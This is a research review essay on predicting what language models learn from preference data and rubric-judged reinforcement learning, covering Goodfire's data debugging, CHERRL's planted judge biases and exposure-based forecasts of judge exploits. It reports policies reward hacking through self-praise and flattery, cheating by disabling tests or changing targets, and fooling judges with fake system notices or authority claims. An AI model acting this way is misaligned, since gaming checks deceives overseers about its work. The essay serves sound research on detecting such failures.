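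A correct description of a preference is not always enough to predict what a model will learn from it. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A model trained on these pairs might learn to leave out irrelevant remarks, or to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

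Movva and colleagues also tested whether one of their features influences a reward model. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data, but they did not train a policy against it. The reward model's accuracy on the safety part of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, and its other scores hardly changed.

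### How the forecast works

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did train policies in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. The paper comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that calls the approach predictive data debugging. Most of the experiments use Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs from the developers of the Olmo language models.

The starting policy is Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers train an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the activations of one layer. Because a single behaviour may be spread over many narrow features, the researchers group features that tend to fire on the same texts into 814 clusters.

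They then run every chosen and rejected answer through the starting policy and record which features fire on more than 1% of the answer's tokens. A feature counts as +1 if it passes this threshold only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score for the pair is the average over its features. For example, if four of a cluster's ten features pass only in the chosen answer and one passes only in the rejected answer, the score is 0.3.

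Next, they sort the pairs into 512 groups according to which concepts are active in either answer, regardless of which answer won. Sorting by the concepts in the winning answers would guarantee a difference between groups and make the test circular. For each group and each cluster, the forecast is the average score inside the group minus the average outside it. If a refusal cluster averages −0.3 on requests for dangerous fiction and −0.1 elsewhere, the difference is −0.2, and the researchers expect training to reduce refusals especially on such requests. The subtraction removes effects that occur everywhere, such as those that arise because chosen answers tend to be longer. By default, the ranking includes only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

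A second version of the method starts from the prompts. It selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly activate a cluster of prompt features, such as those for physics questions. Within those pairs, it tests which response features separate chosen from rejected answers. In both versions, a language model labels the clusters, and people read examples to check the labels.

The training rule for DPO shows why such averages should have some predictive power. For one pair, let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The pair's loss is −log σ(βΔ), and its weight in the update is proportional to σ(−βΔ). At the start Δ is 0, so σ(−βΔ) is 0.5 for every pair and all pairs have equal weight. The first update therefore follows the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, measured by the gradients of their log-probabilities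 under the policy. Later, pairs that the policy has already learned get less weight. Goodfire similarly says that its public viewer for Dolci flags the clusters that DPO's gradient is most likely to move.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To check the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the Llama policy on Dolci with DPO. They sampled the policy's answers to Dolci prompts before and after training, ran them through the autoencoder, and compared the change in each feature cluster with the forecast. R² was 0.9 for forecasts starting from response concepts and 0.58 for those starting from prompts. They present these figures as correlations, which would mean that a straight line through the forecasts accounts for 90% and 58% of the variation in the observed changes. They expected the second figure to be lower because many prompt clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data.

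Both figures come from one policy and one dataset. Bhalla and colleagues also used larger models but do not report R² for them. They do not compare their forecast with any other, which makes 0.9 hard to interpret. DPO trains a policy to favour chosen answers over rejected ones, so almost any sensible measure of the difference between the two should correlate with what changes. A forecast based on word and formatting counts might reach 0.5 or 0.85, and Movva and colleagues' embedding features, which take less compute, might do as well as the policy's own features.

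The same autoencoder produced the forecast and measured the outcome, so failing to predict a behaviour for which it has no feature cannot lower R². A correlation doesn't test whether the forecasts have the right absolute size, and a few clusters with large changes can produce a high value even if the forecasts for clusters with small changes are poor. The prompts came from the training dataset, and the paper mentions no held-out set, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of request. The main text and the appendix differ on the autoencoder's layer (24 or 20) and its training texts, so anyone repeating the test would have to settle which version to use.

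The figure does support a narrower claim. On requests like those in the training data, the average concept differences between chosen and rejected answers largely determined which of the measured concepts became more or less common.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post summarising the paper, states that the company's prediction "holds up at R² = 0.9 against what the model actually learns", but does not mention the 0.58. Goodfire argues that its method directly measures what a policy will learn, while a language model reading the dataset would have to guess, but the post gives no results for the comparison. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method. The post invites readers to sign up for Silico, the company's model-design platform. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes Silico as a research agent costing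 $1,000 a month.

### Traits planted in the data

Bhalla and colleagues also planted five traits, in separate runs: mentions of goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding a position on contested questions, formality and overconfidence. For each, they replaced about 5% of the DPO pairs with pairs whose chosen answer had the trait and whose rejected answer was neutral. They also rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers, roughly 87,000, to show the trait. Without the rewritten SFT answers, DPO taught the traits only at settings that harmed the policy's general abilities. So even in DPO, the starting policy has to produce a trait often enough for training to strengthen it.

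After both stages, the policy mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on benchmark tasks, mostly in reasoning and mathematics. The share of altered data was therefore a poor predictor of how common the trait became.

The researchers then repeated the DPO stage with four ways of suppressing the trait:

- Token filtering leaves the words that express the trait out of training.
- Reward shaping adds a correction to the DPO loss, so that pairs in which the trait explains the preference pull less on the policy.
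- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the trait during training, so that the policy can attribute the trait to the instruction. The instruction is absent afterwards.
- Activation steering pushes the policy's activations towards the trait during training, which also reduces the need to learn it.

All four made goblins much rarer. Token filtering worked less well for the other traits, which are spread over whole answers instead of a few words.

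The paper documents only how Goodfire fixed a known fault in the goblin test, although Goodfire presents the test as proof that it can "find and fix" one. The researchers suppressed each trait using a direction in the activations that they had built from separate examples of that trait, so they already knew what to look for. They do not report whether the forecasting method ranked goblins near the top when run on the altered data without this knowledge. That would have been a proper test of discovery, though an easy one, because counting unusual words would also have revealed the goblins.

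### Weaker refusals after training on Dolci

The clearest finding on the unaltered data is that DPO raised the average rate of harmful answers in all four policies tested. The 70-billion-parameter policy was trained on a different public dataset, Tulu 3.

| Policy | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO without the 5% of pairs that most favour compliance | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
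| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

The policies' compliance with harmless requests that look suspicious also rose, from 88–90% to 98–100%, so part of the change was a welcome drop in needless refusals.

Many of the pairs responsible present a harmful request as fiction. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected one refuses.

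According to Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, the weaker refusals were a regression that researchers already knew to test for, so this was not a blind forecast. Ai2 credits Goodfire with tracing part of the regression to individual pairs. Goodfire had also studied the same problem in an earlier Olmo model. In its *Probe based data attribution*, removing the pairs flagged by a probe reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. Ai2 has an interest in publicising the work because it promotes open releases, but its point about openness is sound. Researchers could look up individual pairs and compare their results with the official checkpoints only because Ai2 had published both.

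The removal experiment is good evidence that particular preference pairs caused the rise in harmful answers. The autoencoder clusters had suggested what to look for, but Bhalla and colleagues used a much simpler method to select the pairs. They took the average difference in the starting policy's activations between harmful and harmless prompts as a refusal direction. They then ranked the pairs by how much more strongly the rejected answer pointed in this direction than the chosen one, and dropped the top 5%. Harmful answers fell to or below their level before DPO, while most of the gain in general ability remained.

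Reward shaping went further by changing the loss to −log σ(βΔ + offset), where the offset depends on how much more the chosen answer refuses than the rejected one. If the rejected answer is the one that refuses, the offset might be +2, which reduces the pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.12. If the chosen answer refuses, an offset of −2 raises the weight to 0.88. The policies became much safer, but three of the four also answered fewer harmless requests than before DPO.

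The other two methods did less well on refusals. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of the results. Steering the policy while it learned from the chosen answers seemed to weaken the refusal direction. Steering it while it learned from the rejected answers worked better, and lowered the 70-billion-parameter policy's rate of harmful answers to 8.8%.

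### Invented links, flattered physicists and dead fish

The forecasts that start from prompts turned up narrower behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues tested four of them on the Llama policy, with 100 prompts each:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best result with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links on sensitive topics (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
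| Elements of an odd genre of fan fiction (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |

The links appear when users ask for resources on subjects such as stigma or discrimination. For these requests, chosen answers in Dolci tend to include more web addresses, and the policy learned to supply addresses that mostly don't exist.

Goodfire reasonably expected DPO to make the policy more sycophantic overall, but the policy's sycophancy score hardly changed on 15 tests covering opinions, feedback and personal dilemmas. But on physics questions filled with fake equations, the policy began to praise the user. The Dolci pairs behind this change contain sincere but confused questions about photons or the double-slit experiment, and the chosen answers open by telling the user how deep or justified their confusion is. Even after DPO, the average praise score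 was near the bottom of the scale. Bhalla and colleagues don't report a test with nonsense from other fields, so it is unclear whether the flattery is confined to physics.

In the fan-fiction prompts, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers contain the scene, and the rejected ones are refusals. Researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for this preference, so it is the best argument for searching data by concept. An autoencoder with 32 features for a whole dataset would probably not have a separate feature for it.

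Bhalla and colleagues chose these four from what they call "some of the most interesting and egregious results". They do not report how many other highly ranked forecasts they tested or how many were wrong. A developer with several hundred flagged clusters would want to know how often such forecasts are wrong before acting on them.

The interventions helped much less here than with refusals. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Even after the researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen answer contained a web address, 354 invented links remained. Removing the whole fan-fiction cluster, about 0.3% of the data, left the score at 3.91, slightly higher than with no removal. Removing the benchmark cluster also failed, with the rate at 28%.

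In these cases, the behaviour suggested by the flagged pairs did grow, but most of the growth did not depend on those pairs. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger set of similar fan fiction in the SFT data. They suggest that the starting policy had already learned the genre, and that other DPO pairs strengthened it by rewarding related writing. If so, the forecast was mostly wrong about the source of the behaviour. Goodfire's claim that it can trace each behaviour to the data responsible is well supported for refusals but not for these four cases.

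Correlated concepts also caused problems in a test on formatting. Bhalla and colleagues start from the exponential formula for the ideal policy and treat the reward as a sum of separate scores for independent concepts. But bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and long dashes are not independent, and suppressing one usually made the others rarer. Autoencoder features were more selective than ordinary probes but removed less of the formatting overall.

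### From DPO to online reinforcement learning

Goodfire opens its post by claiming it can predict what "RL will amplify or suppress", but all the training runs use DPO. The post lists online training, in which the policy learns from answers it writes during training, as future work. Bhalla and colleagues expect their arguments to hold more broadly but do not test this.

The first obstacle is that a reward model adds a second step of generalisation. With DPO, the policy generalises from the pairs in the data to new requests. In RLHF, a reward model generalises from the pairs to new answers, and the policy then generalises from the reward model's scores. From Dolci's physics pairs, a reward model might learn to reward praise for any confused question, only for questions about physics, or hardly at all. The comparisons alone don't determine which of these happens, because Christian and colleagues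 found that reward models trained on identical comparisons can keep different preferences inherited from their base models.

DPO also involves no exploration, because the answers are fixed in advance. A prompt cluster that makes up 0.1% of Dolci contains about 260 pairs, and the policy trains on all of them in one pass, whether or not it would ever have written such answers. In an online run as long as Wang and colleagues' (12,800 prompts with eight answers each), the same share would be about 13 prompts and 100 answers. If the policy showed the behaviour in 1% of those answers, it would appear about once during training. In online training, the policy might therefore never learn many of the rare behaviours that a search of the data reveals, even if the reward model had learned to favour them.

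The opposite error is also possible, because an online policy can find high-scoring answers that resemble nothing in the comparisons, and a list of the concepts that separate chosen from rejected answers does not cover them. The answers the policy learns from also change as the policy changes, which is how some of Wang and colleagues' forecasts went from accurate to reversed within 200 steps. DPO uses the same pairs throughout and changes only their weights, so an R² of 0.9 with DPO is probably close to the best that a forecast from the data could achieve in online training.

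The concepts could still suggest what to test in a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Someone who found the physics pairs in Dolci could add praise to answers about physics, cooking and law and see which scores rise. This would show how the reward model generalised, and sampling the starting policy would show how often it already praises its users.

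## Biases planted in a judge, and which ones the policy learned

Anyone forecasting a policy's behavior from preference data has to guess what the reward model will learn from that data. Experimenters can avoid this guess by adding a flaw to the reward themselves. They then know what the flaw is and how much reward it brings, so they only have to test whether the policy learns to exploit it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants biases in a judge using CHERRL, the Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. In rubric-based training, a judge grades each answer against a written list of criteria, the rubric. Developers use this method for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and medical advice, where no simple rule can check whether an answer is right.

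### A bonus for one trait

Two judges read every answer, both of them the language model Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions. The first gives a clean score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer meets the rubric. The second only looks for one trait. The reward is

clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the second judge detects the trait and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the trait therefore beats an answer with 0.8 and no trait.

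"Clean" only means that the score contains no bonus. The first judge may itself be biased, including for or against the planted trait. As a check, two of the researchers used the same rubrics to grade answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

The researchers planted four biases, one per training run:

- Particular words, which were "empower" in one dataset and "feel free" in the other.
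- Format, meaning a three-part structure for the whole answer.
- Tone, meaning blessings and reassuring closing remarks.
- Self-praise, such as a final sentence saying that the answer fully meets the user's needs.

Self-praise also appears when no one has planted a bias toward it in the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which policies misled rubric judges by writing long evaluations of their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that its judge could give high scores to answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric.

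Each bias was tested on two datasets. VerInstruct (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025, *VerIF*) has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, on things like length, format, keywords and style. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, with rubrics written by 262 physicians (*Medmarks*, 2026). The policy was always Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, trained with GRPO.

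### The same bonus, different outcomes

Six of the eight settings led to reward hacking, where the full reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy did not learn to exploit the bonus during the run.

On HealthBench, the policy learned to exploit the tone bonus by step 68, sooner than any other bonus. It never did so on VerInstruct, although the tone bonus was the same size there. The policy exploited the format bonus only on VerInstruct, starting at step 301. Someone who knew the exact reward formula but nothing about the policy or the prompts could not have predicted either difference.

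The researchers also tested the hacked policies on benchmarks close to their training tasks, without the bonus:

| Training | Instruction following, after VerInstruct | Health, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Bonus for tone | no hacking | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

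All six hacked policies did worse than the policy trained on the same data without a bonus. On both datasets, self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage, so predicting when a bias will appear is not enough to predict how much harm it will do. The policies that learned to write "feel free" and to close with kind remarks still ended slightly above the starting policy on health questions.

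### When hacking starts

Wang, Hao and colleagues combine two signals to date the onset of hacking. The first is the average gap between the full reward and the clean score. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of the answers get the bonus. The second is how common the trait is among the answers with the highest full reward, which they count with fixed text patterns instead of a judge. They smooth both signals over five steps and find the first step at which both reach a threshold.

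The onset is estimated with 12 pairs of thresholds, because any single pair would be arbitrary. The pairs use gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and frequencies of 15% to 30%. The most common of the 12 results is taken as the onset, and the earliest and latest give a range. The range is four steps wide for "feel free" on HealthBench but 142 steps wide for format on VerInstruct, where the trait spread gradually.

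The onset marks when the trait becomes strong and widespread enough to pass the thresholds, not when it first appears. In an audit for an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors labelled high-scoring answers without knowing which part of training they came from. In four of the six hacked runs, 90–100% of the answers from shortly before the onset already showed the trait, at least weakly.

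### Traits that go with success

The researchers define a bias's discoverability as how quickly a policy finds it, and measure this by the onset. They propose that a policy finds a bias sooner if the trait it favors tends to occur in answers that succeed at the real task. Training on the clean score then makes the trait more common, along with everything else in those answers.

They measure this with an odds ratio, using the answers from the first 60 steps and counting a clean score above 0.5 as success:

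odds ratio = (odds of the trait among successful answers) / (odds of the trait among failed answers)

If 20% of successful answers and 32% of failed ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the odds ratio is 0.53. A ratio of 1 means the trait and success are unrelated.

| Dataset | Trait | Odds ratio | Onset (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
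| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| HealthBench | Words ("feel free") | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| VerInstruct | Words ("empower") | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | Tone | not reported | none |
| HealthBench | Format | not reported | none |

Lower ratios mostly go with later onsets. The rank correlation is −0.83, but with six points, two unrelated rankings would correlate this strongly in either direction about 6% of the time. Much of the pattern comes from self-praise, which has the two lowest ratios and the two latest onsets. Among the other four points, the correlation is only −0.4. Self-praise may be slow to spread for some other reason, and there is no way to tell from these data.

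The two settings without hacking would have been a good test of the explanation, because their ratios should be low if it is right and training was long enough. The paper instead attributes the lack of hacking in both to the rarity of the traits, a different explanation from the one it gives for the other six.

The ratio is also not a forecast, because the answers come from a policy that is already training on the bonus. Lyu and colleagues draw the same distinction between their own work and CHERRL, which characterises each bias from its training run. The 60-step window was chosen because no run had reached its onset by then, but for tone on HealthBench it covers almost 90% of the time to onset. The audit suggests that tone was already common among high-scoring answers before step 60, so the ratio may partly measure early exploitation.

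### Larger and smaller bonuses

Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated two of the hacked settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 to see whether their conclusions held:

| Setting | Bonus | Onset | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Odds ratio, first 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Feel free", HealthBench | 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| "Feel free", HealthBench | 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| "Feel free", HealthBench | 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
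| Format, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

These results count against the odds ratio as a predictor of onset. Format appears later than "feel free" at every bonus size, so its ratio should always be lower. It is lower only with a bonus of 0.5 and a window of 60 steps, the combination used in the main experiment. In the other five comparisons, format has the higher ratio but still appears much later.

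The onset came earlier with a larger bonus in both settings, but part of this effect may come from how onset is defined. The gap equals the bonus multiplied by the share of answers that get it. A gap of 0.10 requires 33% of answers to get a bonus of 0.3, but only 10% to get a bonus of 1.0. If the researchers used the same thresholds throughout, a larger bonus would make the onset earlier even when the trait spread no faster.

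Comparing how often each trait appeared is more direct. "Feel free" reached a frequency of 20% at step 139 with the smallest bonus, step 93 with the middle one and step 80 with the largest, so a larger bonus made it spread faster. The three-part format reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312, so more than tripling the reward for it made almost no difference to how fast it spread.

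GRPO's normalisation may explain some of this, because it cancels the size of the bonus in groups whose answers differ only in the trait. Such groups are plausible. In one run in *OPD Before RL*, after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight answers got full marks from the rubric in 41% of groups, where even a tiny bias would have determined the whole update. But normalisation also applies to "feel free", and that trait responded to the bonus.

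Training on VerInstruct may also make three-part answers more common without any bonus, since many of its prompts constrain the format. The researchers trained a policy on VerInstruct without a bonus, so counting that policy's three-part answers would show how much of the increase the bonus caused. Without that count, it is uncertain whether the policy learned this trait from the planted bias at all.

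### Ability when asked

The second quantity, exploitability, is how fast hacking grows once it starts. In five of the six hacked runs (all but Format on VerInstruct), the trait's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset.

The researchers suspected that a small model finds a strict structure hard to write. They directly asked the starting policy for each trait 300 times and had the second judge check the answers. The policy succeeded 100% of the time for words, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format.

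This fits the slow growth of format, but the comparison rests on one slow run and one low success rate. The other traits' success rates are too close to explain any differences in growth. The constraints in VerInstruct's prompts might equally have slowed the growth of format, by requiring structures that conflict with three parts.

A policy may be able to produce a trait on request but very rarely do so unprompted, so this ability is also a poor predictor of whether the policy will find a bias toward that trait. Qwen3-4B could produce a kind tone almost every time it was asked, yet it never learned to exploit the tone bonus on VerInstruct. Self-praise was nearly as easy to produce, but the policy took more than 450 steps to learn it.

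### Too rare, or too few steps

The covariance rule for small updates shows how much the odds ratio leaves out. If a share p of the answers have the trait, its first growth is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (0.5 + d)

where d is the average clean score of answers with the trait minus that of answers without it. The odds ratio is related to d but carries no information about p. It is 0.53 if self-praise appears in 20% of successful answers and 32% of failed ones, and it is still 0.53 if the figures are 0.2% and 0.38%. In the second case, training has about 90 times fewer examples to reinforce.

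A rough calculation suggests that differences in d are too small to explain the delays. Suppose half of all answers succeed, successes score 1 and failures 0, and self-praise appears in 20% of successes and 32% of failures. Then d is −0.16, and the trait's total advantage falls from 0.50 to 0.34 points. Under the covariance rule, the trait's log-odds grow at a rate proportional to this advantage, so self-praise would take about 1.5 times as long to reach a given frequency as a trait unrelated to success. But the latest onset in CHERRL came seven times as late as the earliest.

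The starting rate can make a bigger difference. With the same advantage, a trait that starts at 1% takes about four times as long to reach 20% as one that starts at 10%. A real run would differ from this idealised calculation because GRPO rescales the rewards and a rare trait may be missing from most groups. Still, the calculation makes rarity a plausible reason for both the late onsets and the two settings without hacking. The paper offers rarity as a hypothesis but does not report how often the starting policy produced each trait.

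If rarity is why the policy did not exploit the other two biases, it may still do so later, and the researchers think it might exploit both after many more steps. The count of six out of eight depends on the length of the runs, at least one of which continued to step 631. If every run had stopped at step 250, only three settings would have shown hacking, and at step 450 only four. A claim that the policy will not learn a bias should therefore specify the number of training steps.

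### The same flaw with other policies

All of CHERRL's runs used one policy model, so they cannot show how much the outcome depends on the model. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept the flaw fixed and varied the policy. In its task, an arithmetic game, a language model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model gets one file for its solution and another with the code that tests it, and the main reward depends on whether the test passes. A policy can therefore earn that reward by changing the test or the problem instead of solving it.

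Of eight public models trained with GRPO, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game. All eight had equal access to the flaw, so inspecting the reward alone would have given the same forecast for each.

The result changed when the researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat before, cheated in 96% of its most likely answers. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. In a separate test on three smaller models, with 2,000 fine-tuning examples per run, cheating began later when it made up 5% of the examples than when it made up 10% or 20%.

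The models also cheated in different ways. The fine-tuned 7B model disabled the test, while the 3B model, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. Both exploited the same weakness in the reward, but a developer who watched only for changes to the test file would have missed the 3B model's cheating.

### Forecasting from a known bias

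For CHERRL, the simplest forecast from the reward formula is that the policy will learn every planted bias. This would have been right in six of eight cases, but it gives no way to tell which two would be exceptions or when the others would appear. Whether a policy learned the traits that Bhalla and colleagues planted in preference data also depended on how often the starting policy already showed them.

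In CHERRL, the trait and the size of its effect on the reward were known from the start. Interpreting a reward model's internals could at best reveal the same information, and in practice would reveal less, because a real reward model has many preferences at once and their sizes are uncertain.

Once training has started, the logs can show when the policy begins to learn a bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the six hacked runs, but not the separate clean scores or any information about the bonus. The better of two versions of the agent placed the onset of hacking within its range in four runs and missed by a combined 11 steps in the other two. However, the agent searched the logs after the runs had ended, so it could compare early answers with late ones, which a forecaster can't do.

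CHERRL could still support a real forecast, since its code is public. Before training, a forecaster would sample Qwen3-4B's answers to both sets of prompts, count each trait, and measure how the clean judge scores answers with and without it. They could then rank all eight settings, including the two without hacking, before training starts, and compare that ranking with rankings based on the odds ratio alone and on the starting rate alone. Exposure, which Lyu and colleagues compute before training, similarly combines the judge's errors with the starting policy's propensity.

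## Predicting which flaw is exploited from the judge and the starting policy together

CHERRL plants a flaw in the judge and leaves the starting policy unchanged. Lyu and colleagues instead used judges with flaws that nobody had planted, and fine-tuned the starting policy to write some of the answers that exploit them. Before training it against the judges, they predicted the order in which it would exploit the flaws.

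The judges are language models that grade mathematics by deciding whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that hand-written matching rules almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of the correct ones, often because of an unexpected format. When a small language model rechecked the rejected answers, the trained policy's average benchmark score rose from 55.0 to 57.3. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this model to judge better. It became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learned to fool it during training, and the policy's best score was only 55.6.

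### Counting rewarded exploits

GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

A pattern's propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist mainly of that pattern. Its false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it as a correct answer. Each training step used 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems.

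One pattern is a claim of authority, a bare statement that advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer. In one run, the starting policy wrote it in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. The exposure is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, so about 3.3 such answers should earn a reward in each early step. Another pattern is a claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer correct. The judge accepted it on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of its answers, for an exposure of 1.4. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would exploit the claim of authority first, and it did, at step 60.

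If a pattern takes over after being rewarded a roughly fixed number of times, the pattern with the highest exposure should take over first, and doubling a pattern's exposure should halve the time it takes. Both rates are measured before training, unlike CHERRL's odds ratio.

Auditing the judge alone measures only one of the two factors in this product. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, automatically generates wrong answers and counts those that a faulty checker accepts but a stricter one rejects. This gives false-positive rates before training, but not how often any policy would write those answers.

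### Fourteen patterns, seeded at three doses

The 14 patterns include stray symbols, gibberish, the single word "True", fake system notices and instructions addressed to the judge. Thirteen come from Huang and colleagues, who had seen a policy discover two of them, the stray symbols and the gibberish, during training. The list therefore draws partly on one case of reward hacking.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes such answers unprompted. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers fitted any of the patterns, so their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. To raise the exposure, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of the patterns. They split the patterns into three groups, and each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training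 examples, depending on its group. They made two more starting policies by rotating these percentages among the groups, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. This made a pattern's frequency independent of how readily a judge accepts it. In ordinary training the two could be correlated, for example if judges tended to accept a format that the policy already often used.

The 36 main runs each lasted 300 GRPO steps, without a KL penalty. Of these, 24 used four judges, on both hard and easy problems and with all three starting policies. Another nine used three other judges on hard problems only, to test whether the results carried over. The last three were controls, whose starting policy had seen no planted patterns. The seven judges had between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters.

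Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 held-out problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by five percentage points in two tests in a row.

### Which pattern came first

In 12 of the 33 seeded runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one pattern. The pattern that came first had the highest exposure every time:

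| Score computed before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC, 24 runs with the four main judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. By this measure, exposure predicts exploitation only slightly better than the judge's error rate alone. But a quarter of these runs used a judge that accepts almost none of the patterns, and any score that includes the error rate will get those right. It is harder to predict the order in which a policy exploits the patterns its judge does accept, and exposure has a much larger advantage there. In five of the 12 runs, the first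 exploited pattern was neither the most frequent nor the one the judge accepted most often.

These 12 runs share just three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent successes. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six new starting policies, each with only two patterns, which together made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They paired a pattern that the policy writes more often with one that the judge accepts more often, and recorded their forecasts before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair:

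| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
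| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, but its exposure was always more than twice that of the other pattern. The researchers had discarded a planned pair for which small errors in the measured rates could have reversed the ranking.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, the first exploited pattern appeared after about 280 steps divided by its exposure. For an exposure of 3.3, the fitted formula gives step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. All six onsets fell inside their windows, but the windows are wide for a 300-step run, and all six onsets came early, at 62–73% of the predicted step.

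In four more runs with recorded forecasts, a rule rejected one of the patterns, as if a developer had patched that flaw. Exposure predicted the right pattern in three of these runs, while the judge's error rate predicted it in none. When the rule patched the flaw that a policy had exploited in a main run, the policy exploited another flaw only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

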